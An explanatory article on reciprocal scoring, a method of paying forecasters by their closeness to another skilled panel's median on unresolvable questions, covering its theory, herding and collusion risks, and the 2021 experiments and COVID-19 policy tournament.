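# Reciprocal scoring: rewarding forecasters on questions that never resolve

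## What reciprocal scoring is and which questions it is for

Reciprocal scoring is a method of rewarding forecasters on questions whose answers nobody will learn, or will learn too late to reward a good forecast. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the median forecast of a separate panel of skilled forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method mainly for estimating the effects of policies and forecasting events decades away. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the paper's four co-authors, had spent years running forecasting tournaments, in which people put probabilities on future events and are later scored against what happened. Reciprocal scoring is meant to keep the discipline of those tournaments when there is no known outcome to score against.

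### Why ordinary scoring needs an outcome

Tournament organisers normally use a proper scoring rule, a formula that compares a forecast with the outcome and gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A common choice is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

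Suppose 70 per cent is her real belief. Her expected score is then 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90 per cent to look decisive, or 50 per cent to be cautious, would worsen it to 0.25. In general, someone who believes p and reports y adds (y − p)² to her expected score. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, note that no other strictly proper rule has a penalty that depends only on the difference between y and p. The rule rewards research as well as honesty. If research justifies moving from 70 to 95 per cent, her expected score improves from 0.21 to about 0.05.

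Tournaments scored this way also produced the forecasters on whom reciprocal scoring relies. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, supported five university teams in a series of geopolitical forecasting contests, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, another author of the 2021 paper, clearly won. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes how the project recruited thousands of volunteers, ranked them by Brier score, and each year promoted the top 1 per cent to an elite group of "superforecasters". Karger and his co-authors used a looser definition, telling their experimental subjects that superforecasters were people in the top 2 per cent across several tournaments. Most of the questions on which superforecasters earned their reputations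 resolved within about a year. Their skill on such questions is well documented, but nobody can yet use Brier scores to test whether it carries over to questions about the year 2100.

### Questions that no outcome can score

A proper scoring rule keeps its incentives even when a question is unlikely to resolve, as long as there is some chance that it will. Lehmann (2025) makes this point in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways to reward reports that nobody can check. For example, an organiser who wants forecasts on whether ten scientific findings will replicate can encourage accuracy on all ten while planning to rerun only one, provided the forecasters don't know which. The incentives disappear when there is no chance of a usable answer, which happens in at least three ways.

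Long-range forecasts are the most familiar case. In 2017, Witkowski and his co-authors gave the example of whether humans would have travelled to Mars by 2030. Scoring forecasts against the outcome would have required forecasters to wait thirteen years for their money and trust that the tournament would still exist to pay them. Karger and his co-authors use a harder example, how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Delay also removes the feedback forecasters learn from.

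Counterfactual questions are even harder to score because they never resolve. A government that closes schools can learn how many people died with them closed, but not how many would have died with them open. The effect of the closure is the difference between those two numbers, so no future observation can reveal it. Claims about how history would have gone under different decisions have the same problem.

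A question about a catastrophe may resolve promptly, but the catastrophe itself can prevent payment. In Lehmann's example, a firm asks an adviser for the probability that it will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her fee afterwards. She gets no fee if the firm fails, so she cares about her score only if it survives, and her best report is zero whatever the real danger. The same logic applies to a pandemic that wrecks the economy, and it applies fully to the threats to humanity's survival that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and superforecasters about in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

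A simple alternative in all these cases is to pay people a flat fee and ask for their honest opinion. Many will give it, but forming a good opinion takes work, and with a flat fee they earn the same whether they think for five minutes or five days.

### Why a pair of conditional questions does not measure a policy

There seems to be a way around the problem for policy effects. Karger and his co-authors consider a tournament during the COVID-19 pandemic that asks forecasters how many Americans will die if the federal government mandates face masks for at least three months, and how many will die if it does not. One of the two conditions will come true, so one of the forecasts can receive a proper score. The difference between the two forecasts looks like the effect of the mandate.

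A forecast of deaths given a mask mandate doesn't isolate the mandate's effect, because governments are more likely to require masks when the pandemic is bad. A forecaster who learns that there was a mandate therefore has evidence that the pandemic was bad, and she should raise her forecast of deaths even if she is sure that masks save lives. To see how large the distortion can be, suppose that a severe and a mild pandemic are equally likely, and that a mandate would cut deaths by a tenth in either.

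| | Severe pandemic | Mild pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 90,000 |
| Chance that the government imposes one | 80% | 20% |

Given a mandate, the chance that the pandemic is severe is 80 per cent, and expected deaths are 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 306,000. Given no mandate, the chance is 20 per cent, and expected deaths are 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 160,000. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who subtracts one from the other will wrongly conclude that masks kill 146,000 people. Prediction markets with the same two conditions would mislead in the same way. Scott Alexander, discussing the paper in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, recognised this as the endogeneity problem that economists know from past data, now arising in forecasts.

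To address this, the 2021 paper changes the second question. Forecasters first give a baseline forecast of deaths. They then forecast deaths assuming that the government imposes the mandate immediately and that everything else stays equal in the short run. Because the question stipulates the mandate, the mandate is no longer evidence of how severe the pandemic is, and forecasters can set politics aside and think about epidemiology. In the example, the probability of a severe pandemic stays at one half, and expected deaths with the mandate are 225,000.

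The baseline also needs care, because it already includes a good chance that the government will impose a mandate anyway. With no mandate at all, expected deaths would be 250,000, and the mandate would save 25,000 lives. Allowing for that chance lowers the baseline to 233,000 and the apparent saving to 8,000. The smaller figure is useful to an official who wants to know what acting now would add to the current course of events, but not to someone who wants to know what masks do. Karger and his co-authors acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest a third forecast, which assumes the government does not act immediately, for anyone who needs to separate the two questions. They also warn against asking about a mandate that starts a year later, since forecasters would have to average over every state the pandemic might have reached by then.

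The reworded question is the right one to ask, but it can never resolve. No government will impose the mandate at the stipulated moment with everything else unchanged, so the second forecast has no outcome. The authors therefore needed another way to reward good answers.

### The rule

The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into independent panels, and asks each forecaster to predict the median of the other panel's forecasts. The panel whose median a forecaster must predict is her target panel. If she reports f and the target panel's median turns out to be m, her score is

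(f − m)²,

and her prize shrinks as the score grows. This is the Brier score with the panel's median in the place of the outcome. In the authors' own policy tournament the prize depended linearly on the average of these squared distances. Where the answer is a quantity such as a death toll, forecasters can give several percentiles of their estimate, and the organiser compares them with the panel's.

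A target panel of five people might put the chance of some event at 2, 4, 5, 9 and 30 per cent, which gives a median of 5. Three forecasters on the other panel report 5, 8 and 20 per cent. Their distances from the median are 0, 3 and 15 percentage points. Squaring these gives scores of 0, 9 and 225, and the forecaster with the lowest score earns the most. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the event happens, so the organiser can pay everyone as soon as both panels have answered.

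Karger and his co-authors chose the median to keep a few outliers from moving the target. The mean of the five forecasts here is 10, twice the median, because one person said 30. If that person had said 90, the mean would have been 22, but the median would still have been 5.

Lehmann describes the payment differently, as a reward to everyone in a group based on how close the group's median is to that of a reference group. The original design compares one person's forecast with the other panel's median. The two versions create different incentives. In a group of twenty-five, one careless member would hardly move the group's median and would lose almost nothing under Lehmann's version, whereas under the original rule she is scored on her own forecast and takes the full penalty for her carelessness.

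Under either version, the forecaster is predicting the panel's answer, which may differ from her own belief about the event. If she thinks the event has a 12 per cent chance but is confident that the target panel will settle near 5, she does best to report 5. If she is unsure where the panel will land, scoring by squared distance rewards her for reporting the average of her expectations. With even odds on a median of 4 or 10, a report of 7 gives a squared error of 9 either way, while a report of 4 gives an average squared error of 18. Her best report matches her own belief only if she expects the panel to be right on average, with no bias that she could predict. The method's value depends on how far an organiser can design the exercise to meet that condition.

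### Forerunners

Paying people to guess other people's guesses has a poor reputation, and the best-known statement of the idea was a complaint. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes compared professional investors to readers entering a newspaper competition. Each reader picks the six prettiest faces out of a hundred, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Competitors therefore ignore their own taste and work on "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes thought that stock markets wasted their best minds in the same way.

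Computer scientists later applied the principle in what they called output agreement, where two players see the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, discuss a game in which pairs of players label pictures. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", since a partner might not know the species. Waggoner and Chen proved that such games have an equilibrium in which players report what is common knowledge between them, and that no mechanism without verification can reliably extract more unless its designer restricts what the players may know.

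Proxy scoring is arithmetically the closest method to reciprocal scoring. Witkowski and colleagues kept the squared-distance rule but replaced the outcome with a stand-in, usually an aggregate of other people's forecasts. They showed that the rule stays strictly proper exactly when the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average, though not necessarily on every question. Their own stand-in was the crowd's mean pushed towards 0 or 100 per cent, so that a mean of 70 per cent became about 84. They conceded that any such aggregate will be slightly biased in practice.

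In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, respondents instead give their own answer and predict how everyone else's answers will be distributed. The method rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted, which gives people with unusual views a reason to state them. But it needs categorical answers and, in its original form, a large pool of respondents, and few people can follow how it calculates their pay. Lehmann found that most experiments on it simply told participants that honesty would maximise their reward.

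Reciprocal scoring adds little mathematics to this literature. Court and colleagues had already paid people for film revenue forecasts close to the median forecast, in a 2018 experiment that Lehmann also reviews. The 2021 design combines the median target with panels chosen for their forecasting record and a one-sentence instruction. The short instruction is a practical advantage because an incentive that people cannot understand will not change what they do, and Lehmann blames complexity for much of the weak evidence behind rival mechanisms.

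The choice of panel matters more. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call the method "choosy" about whose views forecasters must predict. They treat success at predicting those views as a measure of intersubjective accuracy, a "silver standard" beside the gold standard of scoring against outcomes. Choosiness is also their answer to Keynes's beauty contest, in which competitors had no reason to think one another good judges. Superforecasters know one another's records, and each can expect the others to look for the true answer. Alexander described the opposite case. If a tournament is full of poor forecasters, the good ones will correctly predict a poor answer, and everyone will converge on it.

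## Designing the panels and the payment, and avoiding herding

An organiser who adopts the rule has to decide whom to recruit, how many panels to form, how large to make them, what members may tell one another, which summary of the target panel to use, and how to convert a forecast's distance from that summary into a payment. Each decision affects whether forecasters do the research and report what they found.

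### A game with three equilibria

Karger and colleagues start from a game in which an organiser asks three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They answer separately, and each wins a large prize if all three answers match. Otherwise, nobody wins anything.

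The game has three simple equilibria, in which all three players say 0, all say 100 million, or all say 500 million. In each, no player can gain by changing only their own answer. If Bob and Charlie are going to say 0, Anna loses the prize if her careful modelling leads her to a different answer.

The model's assumptions rule out the two lazy equilibria. Anna always does the serious work. Bob and Charlie know that at least one such person is taking part, though they needn't know who. The prize is large enough to justify the effort, and everyone expects that anyone who makes the effort will arrive at the same figure. Bob then knows that a lazy answer can't match Anna's, so he does the modelling, and so does Charlie. The same argument works with a million players.

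It works because the prize requires unanimity, which gives Anna a veto. She has no veto under the rule the paper recommends for real tournaments. If she sits on a panel of twenty-five and the other twenty-four say 100 million, the median is 100 million, and forecasters on the opposite panel do best to say 100 million too. Those forecasters have a reason to work carefully only if they expect more than half of the target panel to do so. The paper asserts in a footnote, without argument, that scoring by squared distance from a median will draw out more effort than the all-or-nothing prize.

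It is also doubtful that careful people would reach the same answer. Two epidemiologists could each spend a month estimating pandemic deaths over a century and come back with 50 million and 2 billion. With an all-or-nothing prize, Bob would have little hope of matching Anna through careful work, but they could easily match by both copying the top result of a web search. If the payment depends on squared distance instead, a near miss still earns something, so careful answers can differ as long as they scatter around the same value.

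### How a prize changes effort

The authors' formal model allows for such scatter. They adapt it from Myatt and Wallace (2012), in *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games*. Let θ be the best possible forecast. A forecaster who spends effort e, at a cost C(e), gets a private signal that is right on average and has variance 1/e, so doubling her effort halves the variance. She then reports f, and her utility is

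U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's reports, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the strength of the prize for agreement. Her best report is

f = (αE[θ] + πE[f̄]) / (α + π),

a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say. Karger and colleagues omit the division by α + π, evidently by a slip. With α = 1, π = 8 and both expectations at 100, their formula would have her report 900. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion. Each forecaster has only her own finding to go on, so it is her best guess both of the truth and of the average report, and she reports it honestly however large the prize.

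The prize does change how hard she works. With many forecasters, individual errors cancel and the average report approaches θ, so her expected loss from inaccuracy is (α + π)/e. If C(e) = e, she minimises (α + π)/e + e, which gives e = √(α + π). With α = 1 and no prize, her effort is 1 and her signal has a variance of 1. Raising π to 8 triples her effort and cuts the variance to 1/3. Returns diminish quickly, and halving that variance to 1/6 would take a π of 35.

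### Herding on what everyone knows

Unlike the forecasters in this model, real forecasters can fall back on a web search, a headline estimate or a famous paper, and they know that others can too. Scott Alexander raised this problem in Astral Codex Ten, using estimates of what COVID policies achieved as his example. Someone trying to judge the policies may notice that one paper is clearly the best and report its results. If every forecaster does that, their agreement adds no information beyond what is in the paper.

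Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed a game that includes such a source. Their players want to be close both to the truth and to one another, and each sees a public signal, which everyone knows everyone has seen, and a private one. Let p and s be the precision of the public and private signals, where precision is 1 divided by the variance, and let r = π/(α + π) be the share of a forecaster's motivation that comes from agreement. In the game's only equilibrium, the weight she gives her private information is

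(1 − r)s / (p + (1 − r)s),

whereas an honest report would give it s/(p + s).

Suppose a published estimate is 100, a forecaster's own research points to 160, and the two signals are equally precise. Her honest estimate is 130. At r = 0.8 she reports 110, and at r = 1, where only agreement matters, she ignores her research and reports 100.

The shading is this strong because it compounds. She believes 130, so she expects other people's research to average 130 as well. If they report honestly, each mixing 100 with their own research, she expects their reports to average 115. Her best reply at r = 0.8 is then 0.2 × 130 + 0.8 × 115 = 118. But the others reason the same way and shade their own reports, which lowers her expectation of the average and moves her best reply to about 113, then 111, and eventually 110. This happens even when nobody is lazy or irrational. If the whole panel's research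 averages 160, the panel's median is also 110, and the organiser sees close agreement on a figure 50 below what the members found.

A public source also changes how a prize affects effort. Suppose again that α = 1 and C(e) = e, and that everyone can read a public estimate with a precision of 0.25 without effort. Combining the two models gives an equilibrium effort of √(1 + π) − 0.25(1 + π).

| Prize strength π | Effort with no public estimate | Effort with the public estimate | Weight on own research |
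|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 15 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

A modest prize still encourages research here, but a large one stops it because forecasters have no reason to gather findings that they will leave out of their reports.

Myatt and Wallace found a related effect in players' choice of sources. When attention takes effort, players attend only to the clearest sources, even if those are inaccurate, and they consult fewer sources as agreement matters more. Banerjee, Qu and Zhao (2018) tested this in *Clarity Trumps Content*, a laboratory experiment with two equally priced sources, one accurate but open to different readings and the other clear but less accurate. Players neglected the accurate source less than the theory predicts when they were given both signals, but more than it predicts when they had to buy their information, even at a low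 price. A forecasting panel is closer to the version with purchases because its members decide what to read. They may all read the same executive summary and skip the dataset.

### Whom to recruit

According to the formulas, people with a high α, who want to be right whatever they earn, make better panel members. In the last row of the table, a forecaster with α = 4 would put in effort of about 3.2 instead of none. Past accuracy is easier to observe than curiosity, but the long, mostly unpaid hours people spend on forecasting platforms are some evidence of both.

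Karger and colleagues also rely on recruitment to deal with expected bias. A forecaster who thinks the target panel is too optimistic about pandemics will lower her own forecast to match. They argue that she no longer profits from assuming bias when the panel consists of people with strong records, and they cite superforecasters' good calibration on subjects from economic output to simulated societies. This works if she accepts that the record carries over to the question she is forecasting. A biologist who thinks that generalists underrate the risk from engineered viruses can respect their record on elections and still predict, correctly, that their median will be lower than her own estimate. An organiser can at least measure the gap between each forecaster's submitted forecast and her own belief by also asking for that belief, without paying for the answer.

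### Panel size and what members may share

Private information causes a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few others know. If the other team will miss it, she earns more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams whose members share information freely. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all fifty miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so she should assume that the other team knows about it.

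That calculation shows that somebody will probably find the article, but not that the median will move much. On average five of the fifty will find it, and if they keep quiet, the median will shift by at most a few places in the ranking. For it to move further, they have to post the article, and most of the panel has to read it and be persuaded. The calculation also assumes that panelists' chances of finding the article are independent, which is generous, since fifty people who can't read the language are no more likely to find it than one. In the paper's policy tournament each team had about a dozen members, and with twelve people the same calculation gives a 28 per cent chance that everyone misses the article.

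A better argument for large teams that share their findings is that a panel that pools them behaves like one forecaster with much more precise private information, so the public figure matters less. In the earlier example, with r = 0.8 and research pointing to 160, a lone forecaster reports 110 when her honest estimate is 130. A panel that pools twelve independent findings reports 142 when its honest estimate is 155. With fifty, it reports 155 when its honest estimate is 159. Pooling doesn't help at r = 1, where everyone still reports 100. It also doesn't help if the findings all come from the same paper, because they then count as one.

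The timing of discussion matters because forecasters can herd on their team's running median. For the first four days of the two-week policy tournament, forecasters had no message boards and could not see the crowd's forecasts. After that, they could read one another's arguments and see their team's median. An organiser who keeps the early forecasts can later check how far people moved towards the median and whether they gave a reason.

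Panel members also need a reason to share what they find. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that when forecasters compete for rank, anyone who posts a useful finding helps her rivals. One top-ten forecaster on Metaculus reported commenting less after realising that "it's better for me not to share", and the organisers of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress resorted to requiring three comments from each participant. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem if the organiser pays each forecaster for how close she comes to the other panel's median, regardless of rank, because she then loses nothing by informing her own team. Sempere and Lawsen would go further and reward the group for its joint score, which gives members a positive reason to share but weakens the penalty for individual carelessness.

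### Laziness and collusion

To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputation with teammates, requiring regular visible contributions to discussion, and holding a contest within each team for the best written rationale, with outside judges marking creativity, logic and factual accuracy. The contest is the most useful of these because it rewards work that the organiser can inspect. Good arguments don't always come with good forecasts, but the organiser can also use the rationales to check whether a panel's agreement rests on many lines of research or on one.

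A forecaster can collude if she has a friend on the other panel. The proposed defences are anonymous membership, monitoring of people's reasoning, and more than two teams, with each forecaster's target taken from the other teams' aggregate or from randomly chosen members. Using the median already limits what two friends can gain by agreeing on a number, since one report hardly moves it. They can gain more if one reveals where the other panel's discussion is heading. Extra teams help against this because the friend then sees only part of the target. A randomly chosen individual is a worse target than an aggregate because it makes each payment noisier and lets friends profit from colluding if they are matched.

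People can also coordinate without talking. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested a simple peer-prediction scheme on nearly 2,000 online workers. Such schemes pay people by comparing their reports with other people's. In groups of three or four, each player privately received an M&M or a gummy bear from a house of unknown type. M&M's made up 20 per cent of the sweets in one type of house and 70 per cent in the other. Each player then claimed to have one of the two sweets, and her payment depended on the group's claims. Honesty was an equilibrium, but so was everyone always claiming M&M's, which in one version paid $1.50 a round, compared with an expected $0.91 for honesty.

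Over twenty rounds of that version, the share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8 to about 46 per cent, while only about 5 per cent settled on honesty. The experimenters then tried payments under which uniform claims either stopped being an equilibrium or earned very little. Few groups settled on uniform claims, but none settled on honesty. When players instead worked alone for a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds told the truth throughout. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proves that, for two-valued signals, a designer can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium, but these experiments suggest that people may not find the best-paying equilibrium.

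The experiment differs from reciprocal scoring in ways that probably exaggerate the danger. Gao and colleagues note that telling the truth took their players no more effort than playing strategically, and that groups stayed together across rounds. Each player could also see a summary of earlier claims. Forecasters, by contrast, must work to learn what they believe, so a flat fee would be less effective for them. They also usually answer without seeing the other panel. An organiser who ran monthly rounds with the same people and published every median would lose much of that protection. In a more favourable trial, reported in *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on an opinion platform open to the public.

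### The target and the shape of the prize

The median is a sensible target, but squared distance from it works badly for some questions. Among questions about death tolls, one with answers in the billions can outweigh all the others, so the organiser should put questions on a common scale before averaging. With small probabilities, the penalties almost vanish. A forecaster who says 1 per cent when the panel's median is 0.1 per cent is off by a factor of ten, yet she receives the same penalty as someone who says 50.9 per cent when the median is 50 per cent. A logarithmic rule would penalise the first error about forty times as heavily as the second, and it would still reward her for reporting her average expectation of the median.

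Organisers must then convert scores into payments. The 2020 policy tournament paid a linear prize, but an experiment the following year paid $100 to each of the five best scorers. Prizes for only the top few are easy to explain, but they distort forecasts even under a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who wants to finish near the top should gamble on being right where others are wrong. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing with thirty others on five questions under Metaculus's scoring rule. She finished in the top three 13.5 per cent of the time when she reported the truth, 16.2 per cent when she distorted one answer, and 17.3 per cent when she distorted two. With about ten questions, the gain from distorting any one answer was much smaller.

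Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters who gamble are betting on the other panel's forecast, and because that panel's members are gambling too, the target becomes noisier. A payment that is linear in the score avoids this, provided that few people score badly enough for their payment to reach zero, since a worse score would then lose them no more money. If the budget allows only a few prizes, Sempere and Lawsen recommend a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. They leave the exact formula open. If tickets rise too slowly with the score, forecasters have too little reason to make an effort, and if they rise too steeply, forecasters again have a reason to gamble.

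### Mechanisms that reward private information

Karger later co-wrote *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), which proposes a market designed to discourage herding. Forecasters report one after another, each seeing all earlier reports, and after every report the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the organiser pays everyone else for how far they moved the forecast towards the final one. If the market stands at 20 per cent, a forecaster moves it to 40, and it ends at 50, she earns 0.5 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.20 units. Had she repeated the 20 per cent, she would have earned nothing, whereas in Anna's game going along with a lazy consensus earned the full prize.

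A forecaster who is paid for agreeing with a single peer has a reason to misreport. If the peer can't see her report, she gains by shading it towards what everyone believed at the start. If the peer can see it, she gains by exaggerating, because confident agreement pays more than hesitant agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both incentives weaken as the peer gains independent information that the forecaster lacks. In their market the peer is the final forecaster, who has seen every later report, so honesty is an equilibrium when there are enough reports in between. They also show that honesty can be an equilibrium when separate markets score each other, much like reciprocal panels, but they prefer a single market because each of two markets would collect only half the information.

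The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same prior, and have findings whose errors are independent. It doesn't cover findings that take effort to acquire, the problem reciprocal scoring was meant to solve. The authors also had not yet tested the market on people. Lehmann, reviewing the field in 2025, judged the evidence too limited to recommend using any such mechanism in science, policy or business yet. The review does include one encouraging result on rare events. In a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues, scoring people against a proxy improved accuracy over flat pay about as much as Brier scoring did.

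Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organiser could place trusted people at the end of the market. The same idea works without a market if one trusted panel reports for a flat fee and everyone else predicts its median. The panel's members gain nothing by agreeing with anyone, so the shading no longer compounds. In the earlier example at r = 1, the forecaster whose honest estimate is 130 would report 115 instead of 100, or 129 if the trusted panel pooled fifty independent findings. But the people whose answers matter most would have no financial reason to work hard.

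## What the 2021 experiments measured

Karger and colleagues tested their method in two studies. In June 2021 they ran a randomised experiment to see whether people forecast as well when rewarded for matching a panel as when rewarded for matching the outcome. The questions would soon resolve, so they could check accuracy directly. In summer 2020 they had run a tournament on COVID-19 policies, where most of the questions could never resolve. The tournament was much closer to what an organiser would run in practice.

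### The randomised experiment

The experimenters recruited 1,479 participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They excluded 195 for failing attention checks, rushing or giving impossible answers, which left 1,284. On 4 and 5 June each participant forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York and India, vaccinations, the oil price, the S&P 500 share index, temperatures in two cities and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each, they gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. They had a link to past data and up to five minutes per question.

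Each participant earned $5, and each group competed for five $100 prizes. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's. The control group's prizes went to randomly chosen members. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions under the Brier group's terms and earned $25 each.

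The primary measure of error was the squared distance between a participant's 50th percentile and the outcome. To combine errors in degrees, dollars and deaths, the experimenters subtracted the control group's mean error on each question and divided by the standard deviation of that group's errors. If the control group's squared errors on a temperature question averaged 200 with a standard deviation of 300, someone who missed by 5 degrees would score (25 − 200)/300 = −0.58. The experimenters then averaged each participant's ten scores and standardised again, so the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better. The control group's median is below 0 because a few very inaccurate forecasts raise its mean. A secondary measure applied the same method to all five percentiles.

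| Group medians | Control | Brier | Reciprocal | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 433 | 423 | 428 | 17 |
| Error, primary measure | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.87 |
| Error, all five percentiles | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.82 |
| Minutes on the survey | 37 | 41 | 44 | 135 |
| Sources per question | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 2.00 |

The reciprocal and Brier groups performed about equally well on the primary measure (p = 0.40), and both did better than the control group. The two scored groups also put in similar effort, with no significant difference in time (p = 0.48) or sources (p = 0.72). The prizes averaged little more than a dollar per person and seem to have prompted only a little extra work. Both groups spent between four and seven minutes longer than the control group on the whole survey, and some of that time may have been spent reading longer instructions.

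### Do the two methods match?

Karger and colleagues conclude that reciprocal scoring produces forecasts as accurate as those from Brier scoring. Their p-value of 0.40 doesn't establish this, because a small or noisy experiment could also produce it if one method were worse. The mean was 0 for the control group, −0.12 for the reciprocal group and −0.18 for the Brier group. The gap between the two scored groups is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.07, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.07 in favour of reciprocal scoring to 0.19 in favour of Brier scoring. Since Brier scoring's gain over no scoring was 0.18, the data are consistent with reciprocal scoring being slightly better than Brier scoring or having no effect. An experiment would need about 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of showing that the gap is less than half of Brier scoring's gain.

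The result also depends on the type of average. Reciprocal scoring delivered 95 per cent of the improvement that Brier scoring did when measured by medians, but two thirds when measured by means.

Lehmann argues that Brier scoring is the wrong benchmark because it can't be used on unresolvable questions, so a new method only has to beat asking people without rewarding accuracy. The evidence on that comparison is better, though less solid than the published p-value of 0.001 suggests. That value comes from a rank test, which measures how often a member of one group beats a member of the other and is largely unaffected by how bad the worst forecasts are. An ordinary t-test on the published means gives a p-value of about 0.08. Reciprocal scoring probably improved the typical participant's forecasts without improving the worst ones much, which is good enough for an organiser who plans to use the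 median.

On the measure that used all five percentiles, Brier scoring did significantly better (p = 0.03), but the measure favoured it. It adds up the squared distances from the outcome to each percentile, so it penalises people for expressing uncertainty. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone who gave percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets an error of 1,125, while someone who squeezed them into 78 to 82 gets 135, although both had the same central forecast. The Brier group was told in its instructions that narrower ranges would score better if they were right, while the reciprocal group had to match the width of the superforecasters' ranges. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. Proper scoring rules are better for this kind of forecast, and *Forecasting* (2020), a survey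 of the field, points to some that Jose and Winkler published in 2009. One common rule of this type penalises each unit by which the outcome falls below a stated 5th percentile nineteen times as heavily as each unit by which it lands above, which discourages people from stating ranges that are too narrow.

Two features of the design limit both comparisons. First, all the participants answered the same ten questions about a single day, five of them on COVID-19. The standard errors account for chance in who took part but not in which questions were asked. The two scored groups did not differ significantly on any single question. Second, the top-five prizes gave the Brier group some reason to exaggerate their forecasts. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) study this distortion in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*.

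### Predicting a better panel

Reciprocal scoring was designed for skilled forecasters predicting one another, but in the experiment members of the public predicted a separate panel of superforecasters. Lehmann objects that this is closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. Participants could reasonably assume that the panel knew much more than they did, so the obvious strategy was to give their honest best guess. Someone predicting a group of equals has less reason to treat its median as a stand-in for the truth. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters might behave differently from Prolific participants and be better at colluding.

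The instructions pushed in the same direction by telling the reciprocal group that superforecasters were known to be very accurate, so being accurate was the best way to win. Lehmann calls this kind of assurance the "intimidation method" and finds that it robustly improves people's answers regardless of the payment rule. Some of the reciprocal group's advantage over the control group may therefore come from the assurance rather than the rule. The instructions also said that the superforecasters would earn more by matching one another, whereas the paper's methods section says they competed on Brier scores. One screen listed for the control group promises $100 to the five most successful participants, which contradicts the random draw. If people in that group saw it, they also had some incentive to be accurate, and the experiment understates what scoring adds.

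The published medians for each question suggest that participants had little idea what the superforecaster panel would say. The reciprocal group was paid to match the panel and the Brier group was paid to match the outcome, yet the Brier group's median was closer to the panel's on seven of the ten questions. For daily COVID-19 cases in India, for example, the median forecast was 121,739 in the reciprocal group, 118,030 in the Brier group and 75,362 among the superforecasters.

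The experiment therefore tested motivation. It gives some evidence that people will take more care over a forecast when they expect an expert panel to score it, but very little evidence about herding, because participants who couldn't predict the panel couldn't exploit it. Skilled forecasters on opposing panels read the same sources, know one another's habits and can often guess the other panel's forecast. An experiment on herding would need forecasters like these, some with information the others lacked, and questions that later resolved.

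### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

For the policy tournament, held in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen people each who had excelled in earlier tournaments. The final sample was 22 people. Over two weeks, they forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then forecast deaths in 2020 under each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies, assuming that the government imposed them at once nationwide. To save effort, the organisers asked about 2021 for only five of the thirteen.

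The short-term bundle, which combined a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, ranked first. The stay-at-home order ranked highest among the single policies, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last. The exact number of lives saved depends on how one does the subtraction.

| Policy | Lives saved in 2020, as published | Baseline median minus policy median |
|---|---|---|
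| Short-term bundle | 48,000 | 48,800 |
| Stay-at-home order, three weeks | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Ban on gatherings over 10 | 22,250 | 23,900 |
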